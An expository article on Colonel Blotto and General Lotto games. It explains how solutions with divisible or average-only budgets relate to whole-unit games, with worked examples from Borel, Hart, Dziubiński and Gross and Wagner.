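# Colonel Blotto and Lotto games: how solutions with divisible budgets relate to the original games in whole units

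## Borel's game and the two ways of relaxing it

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players each split a fixed budget over several battlefields without seeing the other's split, and whoever allocates more to a battlefield wins it. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921, in one of the earliest papers on game theory. The model now has many civilian uses. Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020), in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, mention parties spreading campaign money over voting districts and drug companies spreading research budgets over possible drugs.

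Borel considered two versions of the game. In the integer game, the budget comes in indivisible units, such as soldiers. In the continuous game, it can be divided without limit. The continuous game has proved much easier to solve, so one approach to a whole-unit problem is to solve the continuous game and round the answer. This sometimes works well, but it can also give the wrong payoff or miss an optimal strategy that is easy to carry out.

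### The rules, and one game played out

The stronger player has A units and the weaker player has B, with A at least B, and they compete over K battlefields of equal value. This game is written (A,B;K). The average numbers of units per battlefield are a = A/K and b = B/K. The whole-number part of a is m, and the remainder when A is divided by K is R. According to Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, Borel's own whole-unit example had seven units a side and three battlefields. That is the game (7,7;3), with a = 7/3, m = 2 and R = 1.

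A player scores 1 for each battlefield won, −1 for each battlefield lost and 0 for a tie. The net payoff is the total divided by K, as in Dziubiński's *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025). Other papers use the share of the total value that a player takes, with tied battlefields split equally. This is the same rule on a different scale, since a share s equals a net payoff of 2s − 1. One player's net payoff is always minus the other's, so the game is zero-sum.

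Equal splitting is the standard treatment of ties and can be assumed unless another rule is stated. In an experiment that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012, a tied battlefield instead counted as lost for both sides, so the two payoffs did not add up to a constant. The choice of rule often makes no difference in the continuous game, where exact ties are rare, but ties are common when the game is played in whole units.

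In the game (3,2;2), the stronger player has three units, the weaker player has two, and there are two battlefields. The stronger player has four possible allocations and the weaker player has three. The table gives the stronger player's net payoff for each pair of allocations.

| Stronger player's allocation | against (2,0) | against (1,1) | against (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
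| (2,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1,2) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0,3) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

For example, (2,1) against (2,0) ties the first battlefield and wins the second, so the entry is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. The stronger player never loses overall, but every row contains a zero, so a weaker player who knew which row the stronger player had chosen could always force a draw.

### Why a fixed allocation usually fails

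With a divisible budget the difficulty is quite general. Boix-Adserà and colleagues give the argument for equal budgets and more than two battlefields. Suppose one player commits to an allocation and the opponent learns of it. The opponent can send nothing to one battlefield where the first player sent something, match the first player everywhere else, and spread the amount saved evenly over those other battlefields, winning all of them. Against (1,1,1), for instance, the reply (0, 1.5, 1.5) takes two battlefields out of three, a net payoff of 1/3.

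This reply does not always work in whole units. Abandoning a battlefield frees only as many units as the first player placed there, and the opponent needs at least one extra unit for each of the K − 1 others. He has enough in (6,6;3), where (0,3,3) beats (2,2,2), but not in (3,3;3) against (1,1,1). There he can play (0,1,2), which wins one battlefield, loses one and ties one, or (3,0,0), which does worse. No allocation of three whole units beats (1,1,1), so a player could announce it in advance without giving the opponent an advantage. If the same budget were divisible, announcing (1,1,1) would let the opponent win.

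A fixed allocation also suffices when the budgets are very unequal. Dziubiński notes that if B is smaller than m, the stronger player puts at least m units on every battlefield and wins them all.

In most other games the players have to randomise. A randomised strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, from which the player draws one. Suppose the stronger player in (3,2;2) tosses a fair coin to choose between (2,1) and (1,2). Averaging the two middle rows of the table gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so his expected payoff is at least 1/4 whatever the weaker player does, whereas no fixed allocation guarantees him more than 0. This holds even if the weaker player knows about the coin, as long as he does not see how it lands.

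The value of a game is the largest expected net payoff that the stronger player can guarantee with a randomised strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in every zero-sum game with finitely many allocations, the weaker player has a randomised strategy that holds the stronger player to that value. A strategy that guarantees a player the value is optimal. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other, so one can search for the two separately. The continuous game has infinitely many allocations, so proving that it has an equilibrium takes a different theorem, for which Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin.

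A finite Blotto game can still be very large. In Borel's (7,7;3), each player has 36 allocations, few enough to write out the whole payoff table. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, with 120 units and six battlefields, each player has 234,531,275 allocations.

### Marginals and couplings

What rescues the analysis is that the payoff adds up battlefield by battlefield. Write X₁, …, X_K for the amounts that the stronger player sends and Y₁, …, Y_K for the weaker player's. The expected net payoff is

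(1/K) × the sum over k of [ P(X_k > Y_k) − P(X_k < Y_k) ].

The k-th term involves only battlefield k, and the two players draw independently, so the term depends only on the distributions of X_k and Y_k. These one-battlefield distributions are called the marginals of the strategies. The expected payoff therefore does not depend on how a player's amounts on different battlefields vary together.

How the amounts depend on each other across battlefields affects whether the strategy is possible, because they must sum to the budget on every draw. A joint distribution that has the required marginals and always spends the exact budget is called a coupling, and there are often many. Suppose a player with four units wants each of four battlefields to receive 0, 1 or 2 units with probability 1/3 each. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski describe two ways to do this, both of which group the battlefields in pairs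 and send two units to each pair. The player can use one draw for both pairs, which yields (0,2,0,2), (1,1,1,1) or (2,0,2,0), or draw separately for each pair, which yields nine possible allocations. Against an opponent who plays (2,2,0,0), a single draw always produces a net payoff of 0, while separate draws sometimes produce 1/4 and sometimes −1/4. The average payoff is 0 in both cases.

Sometimes no coupling of the battlefield distributions meets the budget exactly. Suppose a player with three units wants each of three battlefields to receive either 0 or 2 units, with equal probability. Each battlefield receives one unit on average, so the expected total is three. But any three numbers drawn from 0 and 2 have an even sum, so the actual total can never be three.

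All of this assumes that players care about the expected number of battlefields they win. Young (1978), in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, points out that in Borel's example, where three points are defended against an aggressor of equal strength, players could instead maximize their chance of capturing a majority. The two objectives coincide with three points and equal budgets, ties aside, but they differ in general. When only a majority counts, the payoff is no longer a sum over battlefields, so it cannot be computed from the marginals alone.

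### Two relaxations, four games

Because marginals are easy to work with and couplings are hard, the economist Roger Myerson, writing about elections in 1993, dropped the requirement that allocations sum exactly to the budget and asked only that the budget hold on average. Hart (2008) named the resulting game General Lotto in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games*. In it, each player chooses a probability distribution for a single number, with mean a for the stronger player and b for the weaker. One number is drawn from each distribution, X for the stronger player and Y for the weaker. The larger number wins, and the stronger player's payoff is P(X > Y) − P(X < Y).

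Making the units divisible is a separate relaxation, so applying neither, one or both gives four games. In the table, the weaker player has 2 units for two battlefields, as in (3,2;2), so he averages 1 per battlefield.

| | Whole units | Divisible budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget holds on every draw** | Integer game: he draws from (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2) | Continuous game: he may also play (1.3, 0.7), or any other split of 2 |
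| **Budget holds on average** | General Lotto in whole numbers: he may send 4 to a battlefield with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing | General Lotto in real numbers: he may send any amount between 0 and 2, all equally likely |

The phrase "continuous relaxation" can therefore cause confusion. *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the step from whole units to real numbers, with the budget still exact. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a recent survey for control engineers, describes relaxing the budget, meaning the step from an exact budget to one that only has to be met on average. Going straight from the integer game to General Lotto in real numbers takes both steps, and either could cause a wrong answer.

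Divisibility lets a player win a battlefield by an arbitrarily small margin. Against an opponent who never sends more than 2 units to a battlefield, a player with whole units must send 3 to be certain of winning it, while a player with a divisible budget can send 2.001. Divisibility also removes the remainder R, because a budget of 7 can then be split evenly over three battlefields.

Requiring a player to meet the budget only on average removes the coupling problem, but it also lets him sometimes send more than he has. The weaker player in the table has 2 units and sometimes sends 4. Boix-Adserà and colleagues consider General Lotto a good approximation to Blotto when there are many battlefields, because a sum of many independent amounts stays close to its average. They consider it a rather poor one when there are few.

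Hart connects General Lotto to Colonel Blotto through Colonel Lotto, in which each player still splits an exact whole-unit budget into K piles, but chance decides which piles meet. If the piles are 2 and 1 against 2 and 0, the possible meetings are 2 against 2 (a tie), 2 against 0 (a win), 1 against 2 (a loss) and 1 against 0 (a win), which average 1/4. In the Blotto table, (2,1) scores 1/2 against (2,0) and 0 against (0,2), which also average 1/4. A Blotto player can always produce this effect by randomly shuffling his own allocation, so Colonel Lotto and Colonel Blotto have the same value.

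### From Borel to Hart

Borel left both versions without a general solution in 1921, though Boix-Adserà and colleagues credit his note with the first description of pure and mixed strategies, the textbook terms for fixed and randomised ones. In 1938 Borel and Jean Ville solved the continuous game for three equal battlefields and equal budgets by a construction on a disc. (Paarporn and Marden date that solution to the 1921 note; Dziubiński, like Boix-Adserà and colleagues, gives 1938.)

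Colonel Blotto came from a puzzle book. A box in Grometstein and Shoham's *Colonel Richard's Game* (1989) traces the name to a 1949 paper by the statistician John Tukey, who wrote of Blotto as someone his readers would already know, and from there to Hubert Phillips, an English setter of mathematical problems who used the pen name "Caliban". In Phillips's problem, Blotto has four units with which to attack four mountain fortresses, and he does not know how the three enemy units are spread among them. He earns credit for enemy units overcome as well as for fortresses taken, so it is not quite the modern game. Grometstein and Shoham cite Phillips's *The Week-End Problems Book* with the date 1933, whereas Washburn's *Blotto Games* (2014) places the colonel's first appearance in a Caliban book of 1924. Paarporn and Marden credit the name to a RAND memorandum of 1950, which cannot be right if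 Tukey was using it in 1949.

In their memorandum *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, Gross and Wagner (1950) had Blotto and "the enemy" attack a number of hills with forces "capable of continuous partition". They solved the game for two hills with any budgets and values and, when budgets are equal, for three hills of any values and for more than three hills of equal value. No solution for unequal budgets on three or more battlefields came until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson found the value for equally valuable battlefields and, in most cases, all the optimal marginals. He used the theory of copulas, the mathematics of joint distributions with given marginals.

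The integer game took even longer to solve. In 2008, 87 years after Borel posed it, Hart solved it for all equal budgets, including Borel's (7,7;3). By then, the idea of a budget that holds on average had already appeared several times. E. M. L. Beale and G. P. M. Heselden used it in 1962 to find approximate solutions to Blotto games, and Robert Bell and Thomas Cover reached it around 1980 while studying investment.

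### Does a relaxed solution carry back?

Hart and Dziubiński show that optimal General Lotto strategies carry over to the integer Blotto game if they are implementable. A General Lotto strategy is implementable if some randomised Blotto strategy with the exact budget has it as the marginal on every battlefield. Suppose the stronger player's optimal General Lotto strategy guarantees v and is implementable. The K numbers in any Blotto allocation by the weaker player, weighted by how often each occurs, form a distribution with mean b, which General Lotto also allows. The stronger player can therefore still guarantee v, so the value of the integer game is at least v. If the weaker player's optimal strategy is also implementable, the same argument shows that the value is at most v, so the two games have the same value. If only one player's strategy is implementable, the argument gives a bound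 in only one direction.

The game (3,3;3), where both averages are 1, illustrates the condition. In whole-number General Lotto with these averages, at least three strategies are optimal: always sending 1; sending 0 or 2 with equal probability; and sending 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each. The 0-or-2 strategy was ruled out above by parity. The other two are implementable, as (1,1,1) and as a random ordering of (0,1,2), and the argument requires only one implementable optimal strategy for each player.

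Dziubiński extends the method to many games with unequal budgets. Where the ordinary General Lotto solutions are not implementable, he devises a constrained version of General Lotto to use instead. His theorems still leave out some games. When the stronger player has 20 units on four battlefields, they do not cover weaker budgets of 6 and 7. With three battlefields, the uncovered games include (7,5;3), whose payoff table has only 36 rows and 21 columns.

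Beaglehole and colleagues write that "the equilibria in the continuous version do not apply to the discrete case", citing work by Vianney Perchet, Philippe Rigollet and Thibaut Le Gouic. They compute approximate equilibria of the integer game directly, with a learning algorithm. Their remark concerns divisibility, so it does not conflict with the work of Hart and Dziubiński, who use whole numbers throughout and only tighten the budget from average to exact.

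The transfer argument is the same for either step. Whenever a relaxation enlarges both players' options, a strategy that is optimal in the larger game keeps its guarantee in the smaller one, provided the player can still play it. With divisible budgets on three or more battlefields, that condition usually fails. For three equal battlefields and budgets of 3, Gross and Wagner's solution sends each battlefield an amount spread evenly between 0 and 2, and almost no draw from it consists of whole numbers. Rounding does not fix this, because the rounded amounts may not add up to 3. The draw (0.4, 1.2, 1.4) rounds to (0,1,1), which leaves a unit unspent, and (0.6, 0.6, 1.8) rounds to (1,1,2), which uses four units.

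Young went in the other direction and used whole units to approximate a divisible game. He gave each of two lobbyists a large number of indivisible units and used the solution of that game to estimate the continuous one. This makes sense only if the two versions are similar, and in (3,3;3) they partly are. The continuous solution spreads the allocation to each battlefield evenly between 0 and 2, and replacing that with 0, 1 or 2, equally likely, gives an exactly optimal strategy in the integer game. But the continuous game does not point to the other integer solution, (1,1,1), which loses to (0, 1.5, 1.5) when budgets are divisible.

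## The budget held only on average: General Lotto in real numbers and in whole numbers

The transfer argument starts from an optimal General Lotto strategy for each player. Such strategies exist for every pair of budgets, whether or not the units are divisible, and each proof takes only a few lines. As before, X is the stronger player's draw, with mean a, and Y is the weaker player's, with mean b.

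Only the averages matter in General Lotto, not the number of battlefields. The Blotto games (5,2;2), (10,4;4) and (1000,400;400) therefore all lead to the same General Lotto game, with a = 2.5 and b = 1.

### The solution in real numbers

Suppose the stronger player draws X uniformly from 0 to 2a, so that its mean is a, and the weaker player sends some fixed amount y. If y is at most 2a, X falls below y with probability y/(2a), and an exact tie has probability zero. The stronger player's expected payoff is then 1 − 2 × y/(2a), or 1 − y/a. If y is more than 2a, he loses for certain and gets −1, which is still more than 1 − y/a. So for every y,

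payoff ≥ 1 − y/a.

The weaker player may draw y from any distribution with mean b, so averaging the inequality over his draws gives a lower bound of 1 − b/a.

The weaker player's optimal strategy is to send nothing with probability 1 − b/a and otherwise to copy the stronger player, drawing uniformly from 0 to 2a. This has mean (b/a) × a = b. If the stronger player sends a fixed x between 0 and 2a, he beats all of the zeros and a fraction x/(2a) of the other draws, so he gets

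(1 − b/a) + (b/a)(x/a − 1) = 1 − 2b/a + bx/a².

Outside that range his payoff is at most this expression. Beyond 2a his payoff stays at 1 while the expression keeps growing, and at x = 0 he gets −b/a, which is at most 1 − 2b/a because b is at most a. His average payoff from any X with mean a is therefore at most 1 − 2b/a + b/a = 1 − b/a.

The stronger player can therefore guarantee 1 − b/a, and the weaker player can prevent anything higher, so this is the value of the game. With a = 2.5 and b = 1, the value is 0.6. The stronger player draws a number from 0 to 5. The weaker player sends nothing 60% of the time and otherwise draws from the same range, in effect giving up 60% of the battlefields to fight on equal terms on the rest.

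Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, credit this theorem to Hart, including the uniqueness of the optimal strategies. They measure the outcome by the weaker player's chance of winning, b/(2a), which is 0.2 in the example and equivalent to the net payoff of 0.6. In their own variant, a scout sometimes shows the weaker player how much the stronger player has sent. He can then match it and win, since ties go to him, or send nothing. As long as the probability of a sighting is no more than b/a, the stronger player should still draw uniformly from 0 to 2a, and his net payoff falls by exactly that probability.

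### Odd numbers and even numbers

When units are whole, the obvious way to copy the stronger player's strategy at a = 2.5 is to send 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units with equal probability. Against an opponent who sends y units, with y at most 5, this earns (5 − 2y)/6. If the opponent averages one unit, the stronger player can be sure of only 1/2, which is less than 0.6, because a sixth of his draws are zeros and a zero can never win.

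Hart found that solutions in whole numbers are built from two distributions, one on odd numbers and one on even numbers. For a whole number m, the odd distribution puts probability 1/m on each of 1, 3, …, 2m − 1, and the even distribution puts probability 1/(m + 1) on each of 0, 2, …, 2m. Both have mean m. When m = 2, the odd distribution gives 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the even one gives 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability.

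The reason for the gaps is clear from the payoff of sending a fixed number i against a random Y:

P(Y < i) − P(Y > i) = 1 − P(Y ≥ i) − P(Y ≥ i + 1).

Sending i thus costs two neighbouring terms from the list P(Y ≥ 1), P(Y ≥ 2), P(Y ≥ 3) and so on. For a whole-number Y, that list adds up to the mean of Y. A player who sends 1 pays the terms for 1 and 2, a player who sends 3 pays those for 3 and 4, and so on, so the odd distribution picks up each term up to 2m exactly once. Its payoff is

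1 − (1/m) × [P(Y ≥ 1) + … + P(Y ≥ 2m)] ≥ 1 − E(Y)/m,

where E(Y) is the mean of Y. Equality holds when Y never exceeds 2m. So the odd distribution guarantees 1 − b/m against any opponent whose mean is b.

With the even distribution, sending 0 subtracts both P(Y ≥ 0), which is always 1, and P(Y ≥ 1) from the payoff. The same count guarantees a payoff of at least 1 − (E(Y) + 1)/(m + 1), which equals (m − E(Y))/(m + 1). Dziubiński and Jahn (2023) restate both inequalities and build on them in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*.

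A player whose opponent averages less than m should use the odd distribution, because its guarantee of (m − E(Y))/m is the larger of the two. If the opponent averages more than m, both guarantees are negative, and the player should use the even distribution because its loss is smaller.

This settles the game when a is a whole number m. The stronger player guarantees an average payoff of at least 1 − b/m by using the odd distribution. The weaker player sends 0 with probability 1 − b/m and otherwise draws from the even distribution. He loses at most 1 when he sends 0, and otherwise at least breaks even on average, because his opponent's mean is exactly m. The stronger player therefore cannot get more than 1 − b/m, so this is the value of the game, the same as in real numbers.

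### What a fraction of a unit is worth

Now let a = m + α, with α strictly between 0 and 1, and keep b at or below m. The stronger player can toss a biased coin. With probability 1 − α he uses the odd distribution that ends at 2m − 1, and with probability α he uses the one that ends at 2m + 1. His mean is (1 − α)m + α(m + 1) = m + α, as it should be, and his guarantee is the same mixture of the two guarantees:

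(1 − α)(1 − b/m) + α(1 − b/(m + 1)) = 1 − (1 − α)b/m − αb/(m + 1).

The weaker player keeps the strategy he would use against a mean of m. When he draws from the even distribution against an opponent with mean m + α, he loses at most α/(m + 1) on average. The stronger player therefore gets at most 1 − b/m + (b/m) × α/(m + 1). Since 1/m − 1/(m + 1) = 1/(m(m + 1)), this equals the amount the stronger player can guarantee, so it is the value of the game.

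In the formula, 1 − b/m and 1 − b/(m + 1) are the real-number values when the stronger player averages m and m + 1. Between these averages, the whole-number value follows a straight line, while the real-number value 1 − b/a follows a curve that lies above it. The stronger player therefore does worse in whole numbers at every fractional average. The table gives both values for b = 1.

| Stronger player's average a | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
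|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in real numbers | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.667 |
| Value in whole numbers | 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.667 |

At a = 2.5 the stronger player sends 1 or 3 units with probability 5/12 each and 5 units with probability 1/6. The weaker player sends nothing with probability 2/3, and 2 or 4 units with probability 1/6 each. Against this strategy, sending 1 unit earns 1/3 on average, 3 units earn 2/3 and 5 units earn 1, so the stronger player's payoff is 5/36 + 10/36 + 6/36 = 7/12, or about 0.583.

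The loss is (b/a) × α(1 − α)/(m(m + 1)), so it shrinks quickly as the averages grow. At a = 2.5 and b = 1 it is 1/60. At a = 24.5 and b = 9.8, which have the same ratio, it is 1/6000. The loss is largest when the stronger player averages only one or two units per battlefield. At a = 1.5 and b = 1, for instance, the value is 1/4 in whole numbers and 1/3 in real numbers.

With whole units, the extra half-unit helps the stronger player no more than an even chance of one extra unit would. With a divisible budget, he can spread his draws evenly from 0 to 5, which is better than tossing a coin between a smaller range and a larger one.

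### When the two averages are close

The weaker player's strategy above sends 0 with probability 1 − b/m, which would be negative if b were greater than m. A different solution is needed when both averages lie between the same two whole numbers, with a = m + α, b = m + β and β no greater than α. In Hart's solution, the stronger player draws from the even distribution on 0, …, 2m with probability 1 − α, and from the odd distribution on 1, …, 2m + 1 with probability α. The weaker player does the same with β in place of α. The stronger player's guarantee is

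(1 − α)(m − b)/(m + 1) + α(m + 1 − b)/(m + 1) = (a − b)/(m + 1).

By the same calculation, the weaker player can guarantee himself at least (b − a)/(m + 1), so the value in whole numbers is (a − b)/(m + 1). In real numbers it is (a − b)/a, which is larger because a < m + 1. With ten units against nine on four battlefields, a = 2.5 and b = 2.25, and the value is 0.083 in whole numbers and 0.1 in real numbers. So whole units never help the stronger player in General Lotto, though Dziubiński finds that they sometimes do when the budget is exact.

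In this example the stronger player mixes 0, 2 and 4 with 1, 3 and 5 in equal parts, so he sends each number from 0 to 5 with probability 1/6. This obvious copy of the continuous strategy fell short against an opponent who averaged one unit, but it is optimal when the opponent averages between 2 and 2.5. Whether a rounded version of the continuous solution is good enough can therefore depend on the opponent's budget, even though the stronger player's continuous strategy does not depend on it.

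Hart later published an addendum with what he calls "a simple unifying formula" for the values. A single averaging rule also covers all the cases. It pairs the whole numbers on either side of one player's average with those on either side of the other's, then averages the real-number values of these pairs, using the fractional parts as weights. For 2.5 against 2.25, the pairs are as follows.

| Stronger and weaker averages | Real-number value | Weight |
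|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| 2 and 3 | −1/3 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| 3 and 2 | 1/3 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |

The weighted average is 0.25/3, or 0.083, as before. It is as if each player tossed a coin to decide his whole-number average and then played the whole-number game. This matches the optimal strategies, in which a player who gets 2 is level or behind and uses the even distribution, and a player who gets 3 is level or ahead and uses the odd one.

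### One solution or many

In real numbers each player has exactly one optimal strategy. In whole numbers there are often infinitely many, because of ties. Take a = b = 1 and the strategy of sending 0 or 2 with equal probability. In real numbers an opponent can exploit this by sending 2.01 with probability 0.495 and otherwise 0.01, which also has a mean of 1. The 2.01 always wins, and the 0.01 wins half the time and loses half the time, for an average payoff of 0.495. An opponent with whole units must send at least 3 to beat a 2 and at least 1 to beat a 0. With a mean of 1, he cannot get an average payoff above 0, so the strategy is optimal.

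Hart found all the optimal strategies for equal averages and some for unequal ones. Dziubiński completed the list in 2012 and restates much of it in his later paper. As before, m is the whole-number part of a.

| Averages | Stronger player | Weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = m | any mixture of odd and even | any mixture of odd and even |
| a = m, b below m | odd only | many optimal strategies |
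| a fractional, b at or below m | many optimal strategies | only one, built from the even distribution |
| a and b both strictly between m and m + 1 | only one | only one |

The three optimal strategies mentioned earlier for (3,3;3) belong to the top row. Always sending 1 is the odd distribution for m = 1, sending 0 or 2 is the even one, and sending 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability is a mixture of the two.

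To complete the list, Dziubiński had to add distributions that follow one pattern for small numbers and another for larger ones. For a = 2.5 and b = 1, the stronger player's optimal strategies are exactly the mixtures of three basic strategies.

| Units sent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers only | 5/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Switch to even after 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 0 |
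| Switch to even after 3 | 5/12 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |

All three have mean 2.5 and guarantee 7/12. Mixing the last two equally gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 units with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A player with five units on two battlefields can carry out that mixture by splitting them 4 and 1 two-thirds of the time and 3 and 2 otherwise, then tossing a coin to decide which battlefield gets the larger pile. The strategy that uses only odd numbers is impossible there, because two odd numbers never add up to five.

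### Hart's bridge back to exact budgets

Having several optimal strategies helps a player who must meet his budget exactly. Hart links the averaged budget to the exact one through Colonel Lotto, the version of Blotto that pairs the players' piles at random.

If the stronger player's piles are x₁, …, x_K and the weaker player's are y₁, …, y_K, the Colonel Lotto payoff is

(1/K²) × the sum over all i and j of sign(x_i − y_j),

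where the sign is 1, 0 or −1. This depends only on how often each number occurs among the piles. If half of a player's piles are empty, a randomly chosen pile is empty with probability 1/2. The payoff is therefore exactly the General Lotto payoff for the two frequency distributions. Every Colonel Lotto strategy corresponds to a General Lotto strategy with the same mean, but many General Lotto strategies, such as one that sometimes sends more units than the player has, correspond to nothing in Colonel Lotto.

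This is why implementable optimal strategies carry over from General Lotto to Colonel Lotto and, once shuffled over the battlefields, to Colonel Blotto.

The game (10,4;4) illustrates the method. The averages are 2.5 and 1, so the stronger player can aim to put 1, 3 and 5 units on each battlefield with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. He does this by playing (5,3,1,1) with probability 2/3 and (3,3,3,1) with probability 1/3. The weaker player must send 0, 2 and 4 units with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which he does by playing (4,0,0,0) with probability 2/3 and (2,2,0,0) with probability 1/3. Both players assign the numbers to battlefields in random order. They spend exactly their budgets on every draw, so these strategies are optimal and the value of the integer Blotto game is 7/12. The payoff table for this game would have 286 rows and 35 columns.

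In (5,2;2) the averages are the same, but the method fails because the weaker player's only optimal General Lotto strategy requires him to send 4 units a sixth of the time, and he has only 2. The stronger player can still implement an optimal strategy, as shown above. The value of the Blotto game is 3/4. The stronger player can guarantee this by tossing a coin between (3,2) and (2,3), because the weaker player can then tie at most one battlefield, and at most half of the time. The weaker player can limit him to 3/4 by tossing a coin between (2,0) and (0,2). The stronger player cannot have three units on both battlefields, so at least half of the time he fails to win one of them.

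The method works again if the stronger player has one unit fewer. In (4,2;2) the averages are 2 and 1, the General Lotto value is 1/2, and the weaker player has many optimal strategies. Some require him to send 3 or 4 units to a battlefield, more than he has, but one is to send 0 or 2 with equal probability, which he can do by putting both units on a random battlefield. The stronger player's only optimal strategy is to send 1 or 3 with equal probability, which he can do by ordering (3,1) at random. The Blotto value is therefore also 1/2. The weaker player has no such choice in the continuous General Lotto game, where his only optimal strategy ranges up to 2a.

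### Where the average is the real constraint

In some settings a budget that holds only on average describes the problem exactly. The best-known example is Myerson's 1993 model of elections, in which each candidate promises money to individual voters and can afford a fixed amount per voter on average. Each voter compares the candidates' offers, so every voter is a battlefield. Because Myerson treats the electorate as infinitely large, the randomness averages out, and a candidate who draws each promise independently from a distribution with the right mean spends exactly his budget.

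In a finite game the match is only approximate. If a player with a divisible budget draws his spending on each of K battlefields independently and uniformly from 0 to 2a, his total spending has a standard deviation of 1/√(3K) times his budget. That is 33% for three battlefields, about 6% for a hundred and 0.6% for ten thousand, so a General Lotto strategy comes closer to meeting a fixed budget as the number of battlefields grows.

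*Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (2021) credits Myerson with solving the game for more than two candidates, assuming they all have equal budgets and use the same strategy. The reasoning behind the two-player solution carries over when each voter backs whoever offers the most. With three candidates and an average of one dollar per voter, each promise should be at most x dollars with probability √(x/3), for x up to 3. A promise of x then beats both rivals with probability x/3, so every extra cent raises the chance of winning by the same amount, and a candidate gains nothing by shifting money between voters.

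Bell and Cover's investment game of 1980 has only one battlefield. Two investors start with equal capital, and each tries to end up richer than the other. Before investing, each may exchange his capital for any fair gamble, meaning one whose average payout equals the stake. The rules therefore already require the budget to hold only on average, and no relaxation is needed. The optimal first step is to exchange one dollar for a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 2 dollars, as in General Lotto with equal averages. The investor then puts the proceeds into the portfolio with the highest expected logarithm of wealth.

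Dziubiński and Jahn connect General Lotto to auctions in which every bidder pays his bid, whether or not he wins. These auctions have no budget, but a bidder who changes his strategy while keeping the same average bid changes only his chance of winning, not his expected cost. Dziubiński and Jahn use this to show that every equilibrium of the auction is also an equilibrium of the General Lotto game with the same average bids. The auction's equilibrium also depends on whether bids must be whole numbers. If two bidders both value a prize at 3 and may bid any amount, each bids uniformly between 0 and 3 and expects to gain nothing. If they must bid whole numbers, each bids 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and expects to gain 1/2.

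Hart (2016), in *Allocation Games with Caps*, solved Lotto games that also limit how high a number each player may choose, and used the solution to analyse auctions of this kind. He found that setting different limits for the two bidders can significantly raise the seller's revenue.

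## Equal budgets on three or more battlefields

When the budgets are equal, neither player can guarantee himself more than 0, because the other could use the same strategy. The value is therefore 0 for every A and K, whether or not the units are divisible, and the two versions differ only in their optimal strategies. Most of the examples below have six units a side and three battlefields, so each player averages a = 2 units per battlefield.

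### The disc construction

In the continuous game, a strategy is optimal if the amount it sends to each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2a. By the General Lotto calculation, an opponent who sends y to a battlefield earns at most y/a − 1 there. The opponent's amounts add up to Ka, so the total payoff is at most K − K = 0. To construct such a strategy, we need a coupling of the K uniform amounts under which they always add up to Ka.

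Gross and Wagner described their solution geometrically. For six units on three battlefields, the player draws an equilateral triangle with a height of 6, in which each side stands for a battlefield. The largest circle that fits inside has a radius of 2, and he imagines a hemisphere resting on it. He picks a point uniformly at random on the curved surface and drops it straight down into the triangle. Its distances from the three sides are the amounts he sends to those battlefields.

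These distances always add up to 6. Lines from the landing point to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones, each with a side of the original as its base and one of the distances as its height. The bases are equal and the three areas add up to the area of the whole triangle, so the three heights add up to its height, which is 6. A landing point at the centre gives (2,2,2). The point where the circle touches the first side gives (0,3,3), and the opposite point on the circle gives (4,1,1).

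The marginals are uniform because the area of a sphere between two parallel planes that cut it depends only on how far apart the planes are, a fact that goes back to Archimedes. The distance to the first side lies between s and t exactly when the point on the dome lies between two vertical planes that are t − s apart. On a full sphere of radius 2, the band between these planes has area 4π(t − s), and the dome contains half of it, 2π(t − s). The whole dome has area 8π, so the probability is (t − s)/4, which gives the uniform distribution from 0 to 4. The same argument works for the other two sides.

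The dome is essential because picking a point uniformly from the flat disc would make amounts near 2 come up too often. The dome is steep near its rim, so more of its surface lies above the edge of the disc, which exactly corrects the imbalance.

### More battlefields and simpler couplings

For more than three equal battlefields, Gross and Wagner replace the triangle with a regular polygon with K sides and an inscribed circle of radius a. The distances from any point inside the polygon to its sides add up to Ka, and the argument for uniform marginals still holds because it applies to each side separately. With eight units on four battlefields, the polygon is a square, and battlefields on opposite sides always receive a total of four units, as in the draw (0.5, 1.7, 3.5, 2.3).

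*The Symmetric Blotto Game*, Gross's RAND supplement to the memorandum, gives a method for the general symmetric case. According to Boix-Adserà and colleagues, it covers equal budgets with any number of battlefields, whose values may differ.

When K is even, the player can use an easier method. He pairs off the battlefields, draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 2a for each pair, and sends u to one battlefield and 2a − u to the other. When K is odd, he needs a coupling for three battlefields and can pair the rest.

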